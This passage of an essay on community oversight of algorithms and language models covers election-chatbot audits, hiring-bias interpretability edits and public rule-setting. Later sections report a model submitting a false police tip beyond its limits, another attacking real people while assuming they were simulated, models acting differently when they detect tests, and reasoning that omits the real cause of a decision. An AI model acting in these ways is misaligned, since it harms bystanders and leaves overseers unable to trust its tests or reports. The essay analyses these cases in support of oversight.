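5. A community representative uses a "capability voucher" to pause the model until the agency fixes it. The organisation might also earn a payment because its test caught the problem.

The repeated test is the most valuable part because it covers the sixth step of the path, which people easily neglect after a victory. The voucher works only if the agency has agreed to honour it, for instance in its contract with the supplier. Mushkani has checked that sample entries fit the ledger's format, but nobody has yet used the ledger to govern a public system.

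Mushkani also warns that an agency could use the records to monitor its critics, that people could submit poor reports to earn payments, and that staff could focus on filling in every field. The legibility trap is another risk. A demand such as "Don't score claimants" leads to no revised model and no test, so the ledger would need an entry for demands the agency rejected.

Pandey and Saxena similarly recommend requiring agencies to publish dissenting testimony and demands not to deploy a system, and treating a failure to respond as a fault that the agency has to correct. Such a duty to reply would have helped in Allegheny, where families could have asked the county to state whether it accepted that the tool penalises poverty. It would have helped less in Detroit, where Tate did reply, but about victims of crime. A useful rule would require an official to say whether they accept the facts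 in a claim, what they will do and why.

### Should communities have a veto?

An agency can record and answer an objection without changing its plans. Pandey and Saxena conclude that participation needs authority that exists outside the institution before any consultation starts. They compare this with early participatory design in Scandinavia, where workers could influence new technology because their trade unions had independent power. Amsterdam's decision to go ahead in 2022 supports this conclusion. If the Participation Council could have blocked the pilot, the developers would have had to answer its objections to the whole project.

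One concern is that a veto keeps the old method in place for longer, and the old method may be worse. If Amsterdam's model really produced fewer false alarms, blocking it in 2022 would have spared applicants the model's biases but left them with more mistaken investigations. A body with a veto should therefore have to compare the new system with the method it would replace.

Another concern is capture, in which a narrow interest gains control of a public body. Four votes were enough for a majority on Oakland's commission, while 145 people spoke at the council meeting and disagreed sharply. One supporter, an immigrant from Vietnam, argued that the cameras protect immigrant businesses, while opponents feared that federal agencies would use the cameras against immigrants. A small panel could easily represent only one of these views. The police or a supplier might also try to fill the seats with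 allies.

Elected officials are also supposed to take responsibility for public safety and spending. Voters can remove a councillor but not a volunteer commissioner, and councillors could blame an unpopular decision on the commission. This is a serious objection to giving an appointed panel the final decision on every system. The objection is weaker where a system violates people's rights, because protecting a minority shouldn't depend on majority support. The Dutch court, for example, could exclude DUO's evidence without voters' approval.

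A temporary veto might meet most of these concerns. A community body could suspend a system until the agency published its rates for each group and answered specific objections. The elected council could override the suspension, but only in a public vote with written reasons, and its permission would expire after a year. San Diego's annual review is already something like this yearly expiry, though none of these places has tried the whole arrangement. It would need an exception for emergencies, and Detroit's ordinance suggests that someone other than the police should decide what counts as one.

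## How could communities inform the oversight of language models?

A city council can suspend a welfare model or a camera contract because it knows which system it is suspending. This is harder with language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, because one model may answer voters' questions, screen job applicants and fill in web forms in many products run by different companies.

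A language model may also have no fixed decision rule to explain. If the benefits agency used a language model to flag claims for staff to check, the results could depend on how the agency worded its instructions. Another agency could use the same model with different instructions and get a different gap between groups A and B. An audit of the model alone wouldn't show how either agency treats its claimants.

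Many affected people never learn that a model was involved. The agency's 800 flagged claimants at least received letters they could compare, but a job applicant may hear nothing, or get a rejection that doesn't mention software.

Language models are easier to test in one way, though, because anyone can ask a public chatbot how to vote, whereas outsiders can't submit invented claims to DWP's fraud model.

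### Testing chatbots before an election

Tests of public chatbots can show how a model serves a whole community. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, tested six models in June 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections. They asked each model the same 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, which produced 900 answers in each language. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. About 6 points of that 16-point gap came from more wrong or outdated answers in Spanish, and the other 10 came from more answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

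A Spanish speaker who received one of those incomplete answers couldn't have discovered the gap from that answer alone, because finding it required asking the same question in both languages.

The gap between English and Spanish is more certain overall than for each model. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% in English to 38% in Spanish, a drop too large to blame on chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, a difference of 11 answers out of 150. The researchers asked each question only once, and a model can answer differently if asked again. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the figures probably overstate the problem nationwide.

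The researchers tested every model except Muse Spark through a developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Answers there may lack the safeguards of the developer's own chatbot, and the difference can be large. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes tests before three German state elections in 2024. Through the developer interface, 45% of answers from Google's Gemini were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. On Gemini's own website, the chatbot blocked nearly all election questions. Voters using another company's app built on Gemini might therefore have got wrong answers to questions that the website blocked.

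States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) classified none of 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in early 2026 as inaccurate, compared with 7% to 8% a few months earlier. But at least 79 of the 402 answers consisted only of links, so they contained almost no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT also gave an incomplete list of candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. To tell whether chatbots are improving, a community would have to use the same questions and the same definition of an error in each test.

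### A tip that nobody knew a model had sent

On 18 July 2026, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages in an automated test at the AI company Anthropic. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the tip mentioned seeing "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and "destructive" submissions, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

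Claude's false tip ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic had found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

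The people with the most at stake were the victim's relatives and anyone a detective might have questioned because of the tip. None of them was using Claude, and they couldn't ask for an explanation of something they didn't know had happened. Even the police, who had the tip in their records, had no reason to think a model wrote it, so in a case like this only the developer can start the process of explaining.

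Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other incidents and says those found so far had minimal real-world impact. It names none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but people who rely on an unnamed website can't tell whether an incident concerned them. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training.

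Communities could help before such a test begins. If asked which actions a model should never take on a live website, a murder victim's relative might well have mentioned submitting a police tip form, which the word "destructive" evidently didn't cover.

### What can interpretability add?

A chatbot can give fluent reasons for almost anything, whether or not they are true. When Google's AI search stopped summarising election information partway through the States United study, the researchers asked it why. Its response cited accuracy and making AI search more profitable. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model has no reliable information about its developer's reasons. Its explanations of its own decisions can be just as unreliable.

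Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each person. Every request included an instruction not to discriminate.

With simple requests, the instruction worked and interview rates hardly differed. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 percentage points to 11. With details about Meta, the three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points.

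Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Someone who tested only for discrimination against Black applicants would have missed them. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the gap remained after they removed that language.

Small changes in the request had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering made the racial gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

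Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for references to race or gender, had another model review it, and found none. They then looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender there either. An applicant given that reasoning as an explanation would have read a plausible account that left out the factor that changed the decision. The benefits agency's letters were also incomplete, but the irregular income they cited did at least cause the flag.

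To look for an internal cause, the researchers turned to the models' activations, the signals that pass through a network as it processes text. They ran each model on texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the position of a new résumé along it indicates how strongly the model associates the applicant with one group or the other. The researchers then edited the activations so that every applicant had the same position:

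*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

Here *v* is the original set of activations, *u* is the direction (scaled to a length of one), *v·u* is the applicant's position along it and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose the groups' average positions are 4 and 2, so the midpoint is 3. The edit moves an applicant at 4.5 down by 1.5 and an applicant at 1.8 up by 1.2, so both end up at 3. The other information about them doesn't change. The software repeats this at every layer of the network and for every piece of text, and does the same for gender.

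After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés where the only hint of race was a college, such as Morehouse, which is historically Black. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than dividing a gap among inputs, because the researchers changed something inside the model and the gap shrank. With this result, they could tell applicants that the model picked up their race and that this affected who got an interview, which the written reasoning left out. The result doesn't explain why training produced that effect.

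Karvonen and Marks could edit only the four models whose internal numbers are public. Applicants or a trade union would need the developer's help to edit a commercial model. The tests compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, and most included no job description. Developers have since replaced the commercial models, so the gaps may be different today.

Research like this has become more urgent as models' written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on detecting unwanted behaviour that models don't put into words and finding its causes. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has recently investigated incidents such as attacks on real computer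 systems. Studying why a model treats one group worse than another would raise similar questions.

### Asking the public about a model's rules

Developers have invited the public to help decide how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, drew 1,127 proposals and over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the proposals that people with different outlooks broadly agreed on, and about half of the ideas in them overlapped with Anthropic's own rules.

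Anthropic then trained one research model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well at language and mathematics. In 2024 the company added one of the project's principles, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to contentious questions and explained their choices. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, then chose some to adopt and left others out.

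A newer exercise was much larger but less closely tied to specific rules. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI in a study published in March 2026. Anthropic says it uses its research on AI's effects to change Claude's behaviour, but participants would find that hard to check without knowing which comments led to which changes.

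Stating a preference is also different from receiving an explanation. Suppose 1,000 people vote for the rule "Give everyone equally complete information about voting", and the developer adopts it. Spanish speakers might still get worse answers, and the voters wouldn't learn this from the vote. Karvonen and Marks gave models clear instructions not to discriminate, and the instructions often failed. People need to know how a model behaves, and preferably why, before they can tell whether their rule has had any effect.

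Explanations can change preferences too. In the Austrian focus groups, three people turned against the jobseeker algorithm after reading their explanation sheets. A survey taken beforehand would have missed their opposition.

### Could a community's report lead to a fix?

These methods could form a loop. A community reports a pattern, researchers look for an internal cause, the developer changes the model, and the community tests it again. This is a version of the path from explanation to correction described earlier, with an additional step to find out what inside the model is responsible. Each part has some precedent:

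| Step | Status | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| A community reports a pattern | Demonstrated, though mainly by nonprofits | Tests of voting answers |
| Researchers test for an internal cause | Demonstrated in the laboratory | Karvonen and Marks' edits |
| The developer makes a change | Demonstrated for a product's safeguards, proposed for an internal cause found this way | Microsoft's changes to its Copilot chatbot |
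| The community tests again | Demonstrated by a nonprofit | AlgorithmWatch's second round |
| All four steps in sequence | Proposed | |

AlgorithmWatch came closest to covering every step from finding a problem to checking for a fix, although it did not look for an internal cause. It told the companies its findings before the elections of 1 September 2024, then checked for changes at an election three weeks later. Copilot blocked about 35% of election questions in August and about 80% in the later check. The group saw no change from the other companies.

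Blocking questions is a crude way to prevent wrong answers because it also prevents right ones. Suppose people ask Copilot 100 questions and 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it blocks 35 questions, it gives six or seven wrong answers and about 58 right ones. If it blocks 80, it gives two wrong answers and 18 right ones. A community might prefer corrected answers, especially if its members have few other sources in their language. Copilot's safeguards were also uneven, and it blocked some kinds of questions about parties or candidates only 2% of the time.

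Before looking for a cause inside the model, researchers should probably check for one outside it. For example, chatbots may answer voting questions less well in Spanish because their web searches find fewer official pages in Spanish. To test this, researchers could ask a model the same question in English and Spanish, giving it the same official page each time. If the gap disappeared, the remedy would be better searches or better Spanish pages, not edits to the model's activations. If the gap remained, researchers could compare what happens inside the model in the two languages.

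A developer can sometimes avoid this question by changing the product around the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an arrangement for ChatGPT to show information from the nonprofit Democracy Works to Americans who ask about voter registration or polling places. This may be the quickest way to help those voters, but it wouldn't necessarily help someone who asked the same model through another company's app.

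Microsoft also gave AlgorithmWatch some data on how people used Copilot, but the group had little chance to ask for more after seeing the first batch. A community that wanted to repeat its tests over several years would need more dependable access to data.

### Will a fix carry over to new situations?

Even a sincere attempt to fix a model may work only on the cases that prompted it. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

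A community can check whether a developer has fixed a wider problem, or only the examples it was shown, by keeping some of its test questions secret. Suppose a community has 150 questions in Spanish, and a chatbot answers 55% of them well. The community gives 75 to the developer and keeps the other 75. After the fix, the chatbot answers 90% of the shared questions well but only 60% of the secret ones. The developer has mostly taught the chatbot to answer the shared questions and has done little about the wider problem.

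In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

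All ten faults already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Most complaints from communities don't come with a test. "The chatbot leaves things out when my mother asks in Spanish" is a useful report, but somebody has to turn it into a set of questions with agreed answers before anyone can train a model to fix the problem. Community members could help write the questions and answers. Tools for lay auditors, such as IndieLabel, might reduce the work.

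### What if the model recognises the test?

A retest can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

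A model can consider that it might be being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

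During one of the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, a related model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether they improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. A community that saw a model improve on a retest would face the same question.

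Bad test results are easier to interpret than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. By the same logic, a community that finds a model discriminating in a test shouldn't let the developer dismiss the result because the model might have recognised the test.

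Communities may be well placed to help check whether a model behaves differently when tested, because their members ask chatbots real questions every day. Alignment evaluations often use elaborate invented situations, which a model may recognize as tests, whereas a voter's question about a registration deadline looks ordinary. Members could donate records of their conversations, and researchers could compare the model's answers with those from a formal test. The donors might not be typical, as in any audit that relies on volunteers, but a large difference between the two sets of answers would be a reason to distrust the test. The developer could help by checking the model's activations for signs of test awareness in both the donated conversations and the test.
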